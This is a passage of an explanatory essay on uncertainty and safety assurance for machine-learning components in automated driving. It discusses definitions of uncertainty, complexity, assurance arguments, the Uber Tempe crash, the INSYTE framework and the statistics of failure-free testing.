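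Walker's definition of uncertainty covers both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense, so it includes an accurately measured miss rate, which Knight would class as risk. Burton and Herd use Knight's terms to describe the purpose of safety assurance, which is to make decisions under risk possible where certainty is unattainable and to avoid decisions under uncertainty. Safety assurance therefore aims for much less than deterministic knowledge.

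People disagree about how much Knight's distinction limits quantification. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use the term "deep uncertainty" for uncertainty that probabilities can't represent, including doubts about a model's structure and cases where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, replies that by "uncertainty" Knight meant subjective probability, and expected scientists to find ways of quantifying it. Cooke thinks people often invoke deep uncertainty to block quantification.

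Cooke's argument is somewhat persuasive for a pedestrian detector. A manufacturer could ask experts how likely the detector is to miss a person on stilts, and check their judgement by also asking them questions with known answers. Their estimates could help the manufacturer decide which tests to run first. But the estimates would still be opinions, and presenting them in an assurance argument as measured miss rates would be misleading.

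Engineers more often divide uncertainty into aleatoric, epistemic and ontological kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as electrical noise in a camera, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when a detector has been trained on very few images of wheelchairs, and more data or better models can reduce it. Ontological uncertainty is ignorance of something relevant that the model of the system does not represent at all.

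The term "ontological" can confuse readers who move between fields. Walker and colleagues report that some authors use it for inherent variability, which engineers would call aleatoric, while Burton and Herd use it for unknown unknowns. The difference matters in practice because an engineer can measure camera noise by filming the same scene repeatedly, but repeating the filming will not add a missing category to the model.

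The three kinds of uncertainty also don't form a single scale. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differ in Walker's dimension of nature, while ontological uncertainty, in Burton and Herd's sense, is at the far end of the dimension of level. It is arguably an extreme case of epistemic uncertainty, since somebody could in principle discover what is missing.

### Sorting the doubts about a pedestrian detector

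Burton and Herd adapt their sources of uncertainty from a taxonomy that Lovell published in 1995 for people making decisions. Lovell's sources were the world, the evidence and the decision-maker, which Burton and Herd rename the environment, the observations and the technical system. A child who might run out from behind a parked van creates uncertainty in the environment. A low-resolution image in which a person blends into a hedge creates uncertainty in the observations. If the network gives different answers for two nearly identical frames, the uncertainty is in the technical system. Greater complexity increases all three kinds of uncertainty.

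The adaptation leaves out possible deception, which Lovell listed among the problems with evidence, and memory failure, which Lovell listed among those of the decision-maker. Burton and Herd set human behaviour aside because they are concerned with technical systems. But if a supplier hides bad test results, a manufacturer will have unjustified confidence in a detector even if the manufacturer's own reasoning is faultless.

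Knowing where a doubt arises doesn't show how far numbers can express it. For that, Burton and Herd turn to the economist Sheila Dow, whose *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (Dow, 1995) concerns the limits of measurable probability. They summarise four levels from her hierarchy, to which the table adds examples:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example from pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome varies by chance, and its variance measures how much | Camera noise changes the detector's score for a motionless person from frame to frame |
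| 2 | The evidence supports a belief only to some degree $p$, leaving an uncertainty of $1-p$ | The detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 98.2 to 99.5 percent |
| 3 | The relevant evidence may be incomplete | None of the 1,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair |
| 4 | People can't take their knowledge of the underlying structure for granted | Nobody can fully say what counts as a pedestrian, so nobody can list what the images should include |

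If the manufacturer tested 10,000 pedestrians and detected 9,900, the interval would shrink to about 98.8 to 99.2 percent. But if the larger sample also included no wheelchairs, the doubt at level 3 would not shrink. Dow, quoted by Burton and Herd, holds that a probability is measurable only if people know both the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. The interval at level 2 therefore depends on assumptions at levels 3 and 4, where numbers are harder to justify.

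Each level can involve more or less severe uncertainty. Bradley and Drechsler grade severity by how much information someone has for making a judgement. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often the detector misses wheelchair users:

- Ignorance: the engineer has no relevant information.
- Severe uncertainty: five test images suggest that the detector misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot, but don't support a precise figure.
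- Mild uncertainty: thousands of representative images support a precise probability.
- Certainty: the engineer knows the miss rate.

Even if the engineer were certain of the miss rate, they could not predict the next miss. Bradley and Drechsler make the same point about decisions under risk, where someone can be certain of the probabilities but still mildly uncertain about the outcome. Burton and Herd, in summarising the scale, instead describe certainty as full knowledge of the real-world system. That is Walker's unachievable ideal, but certainty about one particular quantity is sometimes possible.

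Burton and Herd combine the two scales into a standard for assurance arguments. An argument deserves high confidence if each of its assertions involves only mild uncertainty at all four levels. The pedestrian detector has trouble meeting this standard because, in their assessment, engineers can describe its possible inputs only qualitatively, which leaves potentially severe uncertainty, and perhaps ignorance, at level 4. One remedy they propose is to change the task to detecting every obstacle, human or not.

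### Assurance uncertainty and the escalator

Assurance uncertainty is lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. According to Burton and Herd, it can concern the evidence, the reasoning, whether the claim was appropriate, and whether the argument remains valid over time. In a seminar on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton distinguished arguing about the product's properties from arguing about the argument's properties.

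Assurance uncertainty is uncertainty about other uncertainties. Two manufacturers might install identical detectors in identical cars, where one has tested its detector on carefully chosen streets and the other has a few hundred images of unknown origin. The detectors will miss the same people and pose the same risk on any given road, but the second manufacturer knows much less about how large that risk is. Assurance uncertainty can also be low for a dangerous system, if good evidence shows that the system is dangerous.

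Assurance uncertainty is similar to what philosophers call higher-order uncertainty. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Dorst (2018) says that people have it if they are uncertain what opinions they should have, and argues that it is pervasive even among rational people. An engineer who calculates 95 percent confidence from a test report may reasonably wonder whether the report justifies that figure, so assurance uncertainty need not be a sign of careless work.

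Any answer to the engineer's question can be doubted, which starts a regress. Suppose the acceptance criterion is a detection rate of at least 98.5 percent and the detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians. The measured rate of 99 percent meets the criterion, but the confidence interval includes values that don't. The same Beta calculation as before gives a probability of about 88 percent that the true rate meets the criterion. That figure assumes the test encounters were random draws from the road. The manufacturer might support this assumption with a review of how its staff collected the images, and then someone could ask how reliable the review was.

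Burton and Herd call this an "uncertainty escalator", a term they borrow from the philosophy of probability. This matters in practice because each step can change the decision. An engineer might approve the detector based on the measured rate, hesitate over the interval, accept 88 percent as high enough, and then withdraw the approval after learning that all the images came from one district.

Dow's hierarchy gives the regress some structure but doesn't end it. By level 4, reliable numbers are no longer available and people have to rely on qualitative judgement. A sensible practical rule would be to stop when no plausible answer to the next question could change the decision. If a detector missed 1 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test and the criterion allowed 15, its true miss rate would have to be more than 15 times the measured one to exceed the limit. The manufacturer could then tolerate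 considerable doubt about the sample. Someone still has to judge which errors are plausible, and that judgement is least reliable when the system is poorly understood.

The regress alone is a poor argument against machine learning, since it applies to every claim that rests on evidence. Engineers can usually support the next step in a claim about a bridge with well-tested physics, whereas the next step for a pedestrian detector is often a judgement about what city streets contain.

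### Three cases that test the definition

A claim about how often something happens can be well supported even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Nobody can predict the next throw of a perfectly fair die, so the outcome is uncertain by Walker's definition, although in Knight's terms the thrower faces only risk. In 6,000 throws, the number of sixes will fall between 943 and 1,057 about 95 percent of the time. The claim "sixes come up in no more than one throw in five" is therefore very well supported. Similarly, a manufacturer that knew its detector's exact failure rate could support a claim about that rate even if it could not predict any individual failure.

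The odds are less certain with real dice and casinos. In *Risk and uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant notes that a casino can't be absolutely certain of a 3 percent edge. Its staff may favour their friends, a player may count cards, or someone may have calculated the edge wrongly. Exact odds therefore depend on assumptions about the whole arrangement, including the people involved, as well as the die.

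A neural network is a harder case. An engineer can read every weight, and the weights determine the output for every possible image, apart from small differences in how hardware rounds numbers. Yet the engineer can't say what the network will do with tomorrow's images. Even for the two-neuron network, working out the behavior from the known weights took a calculation.

Whether Walker's definition applies here depends on what "knowledge" includes. In the ordinary sense, someone can know a network's weights without knowing its outputs. The uncertainty about those outputs is then epistemic, and running the network on an image removes it for that image. If knowing the weights also counts as knowing everything that follows from them, there is no uncertainty about the outputs. That reading is useless for safety, because nobody can act on a result until someone has worked it out.

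Bradley and Drechsler describe a closely related situation, option uncertainty, in which people don't know what an action will lead to in a given state of the world. Putting a network on the road is such an action. In their example, an umbrella may not keep its owner dry if it has holes or the wind is strong. A decision-maker can try to remove the uncertainty by including the wind and the condition of the umbrella in the description of the state. Bradley and Drechsler argue that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere and makes it more severe. For the detector, an engineer could describe every street scene pixel by pixel, and the network's output would then follow from its weights, but nobody could assign sensible probabilities to scenes described in that much detail.

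Some objects may be of a kind nobody had listed, such as electric unicycles if engineers drew up their list of road users before anyone rode one. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect some of the names for such gaps, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics and "bolts from the blue" in management. Bradley and Drechsler call the philosophical version state space uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how to draw up a complete list of possibilities.

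Adding a last entry for "anything else" completes the list, but Bradley and Drechsler point out that nobody knows what follows if that entry comes true or what probability to give it. If even the range of possible consequences is unknown, they see no apparent way to convert the problem into an easier kind.

Walker's definition covers the unicycle, but applying it would not have helped the engineers notice what was missing. Burton and Herd say that such ignorance cannot be managed from within the system and that only an outside perspective, with access to other knowledge, can resolve it. A unicycle maker or a driver's report could provide that perspective. The rule to detect all obstacles would also help, since a car can brake for a solid object without knowing what it is. However, "obstacle" is a category too, and engineers might not have thought to include a deep hole in the road.

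### Disputes over the definition

Under Walker's definition, irreducible chance counts as a shortfall from fully deterministic knowledge. If some events really are random, a person who knows their exact probabilities has missed nothing, so it seems odd to call that knowledge deficient. Walker and colleagues can reply that they call the ideal unachievable, use it only as one end of a scale, and separate variability from ignorance in their dimension of nature. This answers the logical objection, but the definition could still lead a manufacturer to spend effort trying to predict individual events when a reliable rate would be enough to support its safety claim.

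Other critics reject this ideal altogether. *Uncertainty* (Dow, 2016) describes a tradition going back to the economist John Maynard Keynes that treats uncertain knowledge as the norm and holds that nobody could eliminate uncertainty even in principle. *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?* (Norton, Brown and Mysiak, 2006) adds that pursuing deterministic knowledge distracts from how people exaggerate, suppress or complicate expressions of uncertainty. For example, a manufacturer with a launch date has a motive to understate its doubts, and collecting more data about pedestrians would not reveal that.

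Norton and colleagues also argue that Walker's scheme is too loosely connected to methods, because it doesn't give an analyst who has classified a doubt a way to work out what it implies for a decision. They question the order of the levels too, because certainty is a state of confidence, and a confident person can be wrong. An engineer who wrongly feels sure that the list of road users is complete would be both certain and totally ignorant, which are opposite ends of Walker's scale. They also warn that listing uncertainties separately can encourage people to assume that the effects simply add up.

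Walker and most of the original co-authors replied in *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"* (Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues, 2006). They had made the definitions broad so that several disciplines could use them, and they intended the scheme for reflection and communication. They agreed that uncertainties can amplify or dampen one another and that analysts need to study how. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had meanwhile built the scheme into its guidance for assessors, along with a checklist and a set of analytical methods.

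The reply also acknowledges that when experts used the scheme to describe uncertainties about genetically modified crops, their answers differed widely. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the experts disagreed about the crops or just understood the terms differently, though asking them to justify their answers helped somewhat. Safety engineers could have the same problem with "severe" and "mild". The definition is useful for prompting people to look for doubts they might otherwise overlook, but it can't support a claim that one detector involves twice as much uncertainty as another.

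The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also disputed. Walker and colleagues themselves cite work showing that drawing it is often a matter of convenience and judgement, which depends on the problem and on the current state of knowledge. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people standing at a kerb step into the road. If a system records only their positions, who steps out appears random, with a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Suppose a new sensor then shows that 19 of the 50 people facing the road step out, but only 1 of the 50 facing away does. The average variance falls to about 0.13. The people behave as before, but part of the apparent randomness has turned out to be missing information.

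A claim that some uncertainty is irreducible is incomplete unless it specifies the sensors and the model. Once these are specified, the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is still useful because it shows whether collecting more of the same data could help. For example, if a manufacturer called its cars' missed detections at night aleatoric, that might be true for a car with only an ordinary camera but false for one that also had a thermal camera. The manufacturer would then have to explain in its assurance argument why it did not install a thermal camera.

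## Why safety claims get harder as environment, task, data and model grow more complex

A manufacturer can remove some doubts about its pedestrian detector by working more carefully, for example by testing on streets from more than one district. Other doubts remain because the job itself is complicated. Burton and Herd attribute these to complexity. Set out as premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

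1. To support a safety claim, engineers need to know which inputs the system will meet, what correct behaviour would be for each of them, how well the data represent those inputs, and what the model does with them.
2. Each kind of knowledge is harder to get when the thing it concerns (environment, task, data or model) is more complex.
3. Each kind rests on the one before. A test score is worth no more than the test images, and nobody can judge the images without a description of the streets and the task. So strength in one place can't make up for weakness in another.

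For a given amount of effort, confidence in a safety claim falls as complexity rises. A system with a more complex detector could still hit fewer people than one with a simple detector, even if its safety is less certain. Supporting the claim is harder but not impossible, because a manufacturer can spend more on finding out whether it is true.

### Complex systems and the semantic gap

In complexity science, a system is complex if interactions between its parts produce behaviour that nobody could predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Motorway traffic is an example, because it can bunch into stop-start jams that no driver intends. A mechanical watch has hundreds of parts but is not complex in this sense, because a watchmaker can predict what it will do.

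Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, apply this idea to a fatal crash. In March 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software's classification of the pedestrian changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and after each change it restarted its prediction of the pedestrian's path. It detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was unavoidable. But its designers had made it suppress braking in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on an attentive operator to take over. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking so that it wouldn't conflict with the software under test. The danger came from the combination of these design choices, each of which had been made for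 a reason.

Someone could probably have predicted this crash by tracing what the code would do with a classification that kept changing and a distracted operator. "Nobody could predict it" is therefore often too strong, and in practice means that predicting it would have taken a lot of work and asking the right question. That weaker claim is enough for the complexity argument, which is only that knowledge becomes harder to get as complexity grows.

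Complexity also makes it harder to specify what a system should do. The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd trace this gap to three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

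Suppose a carmaker wants its car to give way to people who are about to cross the road. Human drivers judge this from posture and glances, but mostly can't explain how. An engineer might specify "stop for anyone within one metre of the kerb who faces the road". The car would then stop for people waiting for a bus, but not for a child running towards the road from three metres away. The engineer could add rules for both cases, but there would be others that the rules didn't cover.

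Machine learning still leaves a gap in the specification, because labelled images replace part of it and the objectives, as *The Safety of Autonomy* puts it, "are not directly defined". Engineers don't yet have a standard way to deal with this. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) reports little work on systematically deriving safety requirements for learned components or tracing them back to requirements on the whole system.

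### Environment and task

Even a short description of driving conditions produces a lot of cases. Herd and Burton give an example with seven attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | morning, day, evening, night | 4 |
| Haze or fog | no, yes | 2 |
| Street condition | dry, wet, icy, snow, broken | 5 |
| Sky | cloudy, clear, no | 3 |
| Rain | no, yes | 2 |
| Reflection on road | no, yes | 2 |
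| Shadow on road | no, yes | 2 |

That makes 4 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 960 combinations. The list contains nothing about pedestrians. Adding ten yes-or-no attributes for them, such as whether the person uses a wheelchair, carries an umbrella or wears a reflective jacket, would double the total ten times, to 983,040.

The multiplication somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some combinations never occur and engineers often settle for covering every pair of values. They assume that most failures depend on only one or two attributes. The original list has 167 pairs and the longer one has 747, but a single test scene covers many pairs, so the number of cases is manageable if that assumption is right. Testing pairs could still miss a failure that occurs only when night, a wet road and a reflective jacket are combined, and testing combinations of listed attributes doesn't cover an attribute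 that nobody listed.

The environment can also react to the system. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop, some will step out more boldly, and the manufacturer's description of how people cross the road will no longer be accurate. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that sensors give a distorted view of the environment, as when manhole covers cause spurious radar reflections.

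Two systems on the same street can have tasks of very different difficulty. A car that has to stop for any solid object only needs to detect that something is in the way. Recognising a pedestrian is harder, because a person can't be defined by particular pixels, and predicting whether that person will cross is harder still. Burton and Herd relate the complexity of a task to the number of examples a system needs to learn it.

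Rueß and Burton separate difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique. If nobody can say what counts as a pedestrian about to cross, a programmer writing rules by hand has the same problem as someone training a network. Some of the difficulty blamed on machine learning therefore comes from the tasks it is used for. In practice the two sources are hard to separate, because people use machine learning largely for tasks they can't specify.

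### Data and model

A classifier used on more varied streets needs to be tested on more varied images. Herd and Burton tested a traffic-sign classifier on 480 images of construction signs, a reasonable number for estimating an overall detection rate. But spread over the 960 driving conditions above, those images would average only one for every two conditions.

Labels are another source of doubt. People who label images by hand make mistakes, and Burton and Herd warn that these may be more common for some classes of input. If labellers often overlook people in dark clothing, the test counts the detector as correct when it misses the same people. Computer-generated images have accurate labels because the software records where it places each pedestrian. But the manufacturer then has to argue that the images resemble real streets closely enough, and designed scenes are less likely to contain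 unknown triggering conditions.

A complex model makes safety claims harder because engineers can't easily tell what it has learned. Burton and Herd argue that a model performs best when its complexity matches the task's. A very flexible model on a simple task may fit noise, while a simple model on a hard task misses relationships that matter.

Complexity in the environment, task, data and model may often occur together. A varied environment makes the task harder, and a harder task needs more data and a more flexible model, which people understand less well. Rueß and Burton describe the same pattern for perception, where engineers adopt machine learning to cope with noisy, incomplete inputs but in doing so introduce a new class of uncertainty.

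### A learned function with a convincing argument

The simple learned function from the 2021 project mentioned earlier recognised tyre noise. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues worked on it at the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche (*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, 2021). Microphones in the wheel housings pick up the sound of the road, and a classifier reports whether the surface is dry. The car then adapts its chassis control to the available grip.

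The classifier labels a road "dry" or "not dry", and only a false "dry" is dangerous, because a false "not dry" just makes the car too cautious. The safety requirement therefore prohibited false "dry" reports. The team gave this requirement the second-lowest of ISO 26262's four integrity levels. Whenever predictions conflicted, the system output "not dry".

The model was simple too. Training produced a prototype, a typical pattern of sound features for a dry road. A new sample $x$ counts as dry only if it lies within a distance $\theta$ of the prototype $p$:

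$$\lVert x-p\rVert \le \theta$$

Engineers could inspect the prototype and check that it matched what they knew about dry roads. The rule also limits the effect of small disturbances, because changing a sample by some amount can't change its distance from the prototype by more than that amount. So if a wet-road sample lies 0.3 units beyond the threshold, no disturbance smaller than 0.3 can cause it to be classified as dry. For a neural network, engineers would need a verifier to establish this, one sample at a time.

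The guarantee assumes a fixed prototype, but the software moved it to suit the driving situation, which sometimes brought it slightly closer to the sounds of roads that weren't dry. The classifier also generalised poorly to completely new kinds of surface.

Describing the environment was difficult even here. Tyres vary in rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions, and the road surface and the medium that carries the sound also vary. There were more combinations than the team could test, so it used expert judgement to reduce them. For example, it tested only the smallest and largest tyres because it found no sign that tyre size interacted with other factors. The engineers then checked the description in field tests and revised it when they found anomalies it couldn't explain.

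The team called its own argument convincing but recommended that a qualified outsider review it. The team also didn't settle what statistical level of performance the classifier should have to demonstrate. The project therefore shows that simplicity makes an argument much easier to build, but doesn't offer a claim with both a failure rate and a stated confidence.

### Claim points and the pedestrian detector

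Burton and Herd examine the much harder case of pedestrian recognition using a method from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues. Safety arguments had often mixed reasons why a system is safe with reasons for trusting the argument, which tended to make them long and rambling. Hawkins and colleagues proposed writing two linked documents instead, a safety argument that explains how engineers control each hazard and a confidence argument that explains why anyone should believe the safety argument.

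Assurance claim points connect the two. Each marks a place where the safety argument asserts something that a sceptic could question:

- An asserted inference is a step from some claims to another. A manufacturer may reason that a car is acceptably safe because its engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list.
- An asserted context is background that the argument takes as given, such as the list of hazards itself.
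- An asserted solution is the use of a piece of evidence, for example a test report, to support a claim.

At each point, the confidence argument must justify the assertion, identify the remaining doubts, and show that they are too small to matter. Suppose a test report records that the detector found 990 of 1,000 pedestrians. The confidence argument might include evidence that the testers followed their procedure and tested the right version of the software, along with a discussion of what the sample left out. Claim points have been part of the Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, since the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021).

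Burton and Herd's analysis covers three claims about a pedestrian detector. One concerns extra safeguards around the network, in particular an out-of-distribution detector, which is software that flags inputs unlike the training data so that the car can react cautiously. This claim has three claim points, so the analysis has five entries:

| Assertion | Type | Doubt | Proposed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
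| The evidence shows that engineers have defined the possible inputs well enough | Solution | People don't fully understand what constitutes a pedestrian | Detect all obstacles, restrict the environment, keep collecting observations |
| The detailed requirements add up to safe detection | Inference | The chosen properties may not reflect the weaknesses that cause harm | Analyse safety systematically, using measured performance |
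| Engineers know which inputs count as unfamiliar | Context | That depends on the incomplete definition of the inputs, and the network is hard to interpret | As for the definition of the inputs |
| The evidence shows that the safeguard catches unfamiliar inputs | Solution | Such inputs are rare and poorly defined, so its effectiveness is hard to measure | Run dedicated tests, including synthetic and altered images |
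| Catching unfamiliar inputs makes the system safer | Inference | Engineers don't know how much these inputs contribute to the failure rate | Run experiments on how often they occur and cause errors |

The out-of-distribution detector is meant to protect the car from things its designers didn't think of. But to measure how well it works, engineers need to say which inputs it should flag, and they can't do that without a definition of ordinary inputs, which they lack. They can show it a thousand pictures of kangaroos and count how many it flags, but they still wouldn't know how it handles an unusual pushchair. Here the weakness in the specification also weakens the safeguard, as we would expect from premise 3.

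The analysis is an illustration. Burton and Herd judged how serious each doubt is without running an experiment, and another team might grade the doubts differently. But the safeguard depends on the definition whatever the grades. Two of their three remedies for the worst doubt simplify the task or the environment, and the third is to keep collecting observations, so none of them calls for a better network.

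### Larger models that perform better

Premise 2 is probably weakest on models. Larger neural networks often do better on new inputs than smaller ones, which is a problem for the view that complexity undermines safety claims.

Burton and Herd describe model complexity with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from classical learning theory. It is the largest number of points that a type of model can separate into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A line can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but for any four points there is some split that no line can make. One classical bound, for a yes-or-no classifier with VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, is

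$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln\frac{2n}{d}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the examples are independent draws from the conditions of use. With 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the square root is about 5 percentage points for $d=10$, but 81 points for $d=10{,}000$.

Herd and Burton trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, to classify traffic signs using 51,840 images. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so the bound allows this network an error rate of up to 100 percent. Yet it classified 98 percent of the test images correctly. Errors on new data often keep falling as developers enlarge a network, even after it is big enough to memorise its training data. Burton and Herd's warning about overly flexible models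 is therefore an unreliable guide to modern networks. They acknowledge that the VC dimension of a real model is hard to measure and point to research on alternatives, such as the smallest number of dimensions in which a network needs to vary during training.

The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, as the results for image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition showed.

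Performance provides some grounds for a safety claim, so someone defending premise 2 could reply that better performance isn't the same as better grounds, but would be only partly right. Suppose the acceptance criterion is at most 1 miss in 1,000, and a manufacturer tests two detectors on 5,000 representative encounters each. The simple one misses 4 pedestrians and the large one misses 1. By the earlier Beta calculation, the probability of meeting the criterion is about 56 percent for the simple detector and 96 percent for the large one, so the claim about the more complex model is much better supported.

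But the calculation assumes that the encounters were representative. If the manufacturer wants to sell the car in a city with different street lighting, it needs some reason to think the results will hold there. Engineers could look at the tyre-noise recogniser's prototype and work out which changes would matter, but with the large network they mostly have to collect new data. Model complexity therefore makes it harder to say why a system works and where it will stop working, though not necessarily harder to measure how well it works where engineers tested it.

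Premise 2 has exceptions for environments too. A whole country's traffic is more complex than the traffic at one junction, but next year's road deaths are easier to forecast for the country, in percentage terms, because random local variation averages out. A fleet's overall failure rate may likewise be easier to forecast if the fleet is large and drives on varied roads. This requires failures to be mostly independent, so averaging doesn't help if a software update or a new style of reflective jacket affects every car at once.

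### Safety measures outside the model

Premise 3 is hard to reconcile with Burton and Herd's conclusions. They think a convincing argument may eventually be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well. They also think one might be possible if the system is opaque but its task is well defined and fairly simple. They call such an argument "not conceivable" with current methods only when environment, task and system are all highly uncertain. If they are right, low uncertainty about the system or the task can sometimes compensate for high uncertainty elsewhere.

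In an earlier version of the tyre-noise recogniser, the chassis control limited how the car could respond to a report of a dry road. A wrong report could do so little harm that the hazard analysis required only ordinary quality management for the classifier. Engineers could rely on what they knew about the car instead of what they knew about the classifier. The classifier needed a demanding safety argument only when the team considered loosening those limits to get more benefit from it.

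This suggests a narrower version of premise 3. A claim about the model's performance depends on the data, and the value of the data depends on the specification. But a claim about the whole car need not depend on the model's performance if something simpler limits the consequences of its errors. Redundant sensors can also limit these consequences, though their errors may coincide.

Such a bound is harder to find for a pedestrian detector. Missing a person can be fatal at ordinary speeds, and a speed limit low enough to make every miss harmless would leave the car nearly useless. Protective measures may also depend on the same incomplete specification, as the out-of-distribution detector does. Outside measures can therefore make a safety claim defensible only if engineers can justify them without knowing where the model will fail.

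Premise 3 also oversimplifies the order of dependence. In the tyre-noise project, surprising test results led engineers to correct their description of the environment. Good data can therefore improve a weak specification, but only for conditions that someone has encountered and recorded.

### Measuring complexity

If confidence falls as complexity rises, it would help to know how complex a given system is. The word itself is a problem, and Sutherland, Beale and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Variations in Meaning*, offer systems engineers guidance on its different uses. A practical attempt at classification comes from Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*. Their framework rates an AI system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions:

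| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Design | Underspecification, adaptiveness |
| Functionality | Breadth (range of tasks), depth (complexity of each task) |
| Operating environment | Diversity, dynamism (how often, how fast and how much it changes) |
| Independence from people | From intervention, from oversight |

Each level has a description. On environmental diversity, for instance, a system scores 0 if it is the only thing in its environment and 5 if there is no limit to the kinds of things it may meet or how they may interact. A system's eight scores form a shape on an eight-spoked chart. With six levels on each dimension, there are $6^8$, or 1,679,616, possible shapes.

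INSYTE captures much of the difference between the two systems discussed above, but it covers the environment and task better than the data and model. A pedestrian detector on city streets would score at or near 5 on both environmental dimensions, well above the tyre-noise classifier. But both systems learned most of what they do from labelled examples, so by the published descriptions both would probably score 3 for underspecification. INSYTE has no dimension for data quality or for whether engineers can inspect the model, which was a large part of why the tyre-noise argument worked.

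The levels are also ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and adding up the scores would mean little. Porter and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators and insurers could derive an overall risk score from them. They accept that choosing a level takes judgement, and advise choosing the higher one when in doubt. Sixteen people evaluated the framework by applying it to systems such as robotaxis and medical robots, and fifteen of them saw a potential use for it in their work. The evaluation assessed whether INSYTE was usable and useful, but not whether different people give the same system the same scores or whether systems with high scores tend to have weak safety arguments.

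Premise 2 therefore supports comparisons between similar cases, such as the same detector on a motorway and in a city centre, where one environment contains nearly everything in the other plus more. It doesn't specify how much harder safety claims get as complexity grows, and it can't show whether a surgical robot is harder to assure than a delivery drone. Burton and Herd list a better definition of task and environmental complexity as future work.

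### End-to-end driving and general-purpose models

Most of the argument so far assumes a car with separate parts, in which one network finds pedestrians and other software decides what to do. An end-to-end driving model uses a single learned system to turn camera images into driving commands. In 2022 Rueß and Burton could still treat this design as an exception, citing an experimental system from the chipmaker Nvidia.

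A requirement such as "a box within 20 centimetres of every pedestrian" may not apply to an end-to-end system, because the model needn't draw boxes. Engineers have to write the guarantee about the car's driving instead. They can then measure the driving directly and no longer need to argue that good boxes lead to safe driving. But the task becomes all of driving, which widens the semantic gap. Recorded images are also less useful for testing, because each driving command changes what the camera records next. And when the car does something dangerous, engineers have fewer intermediate outputs to inspect for the cause.

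General-purpose models make safety claims harder still because their task has no fixed boundary. The same model can write programs, answer medical questions and operate other software. In INSYTE's terms, these models can reach the top level on several dimensions at once. At the highest level of underspecification, people supply mostly high-level objectives. Porter and colleagues note that an agent built on such a model may have no explicit constraints and may infer how to pursue its objectives from the underlying model's training data. They also think that greater breadth may make emergent behaviour more likely, and that even expert users probably cannot check very deep tasks in real time.

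For such a model, premise 1 already fails. The safety contract requires a set of inputs and a guarantee for each of them, but users keep inventing new tasks, and each request is a new specification with its own semantic gap. If someone asks an agent to "clear out my inbox", the agent has to work out whether that includes deleting unread messages from a lawyer. Its developer can't have listed the correct behaviour for every such request in advance.

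A hospital that uses the same model only to draft appointment letters can describe its inputs and define a bad letter, so it can at least state a safety claim about that use. The claim would not apply to a second hospital that let the model change prescriptions. Developers can also make claims that don't require a full list of tasks, such as that a model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a particular weapon. Such claims become harder to support as models learn more.

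## What testing can and cannot establish

When engineers can't prove a safety claim or predict a model's behavior from its weights, they have to run the system and count its failures. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare failures need to be and how closely the test resembles real use.

### The failure-free testing rule

Suppose a manufacturer's limit for its pedestrian detector is 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. If the true miss rate were exactly $p$, the detector would get through $n$ independent encounters without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The manufacturer wants a test that a detector at or above the limit would pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

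$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 20$ is about 2.996 and, for small $p$, $-\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $p$. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 encounters without a miss.

The 95 percent confidence means that an inadequate detector would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time. It isn't necessarily the probability that this detector meets the limit, although the earlier Beta calculation gives almost the same number for that probability.

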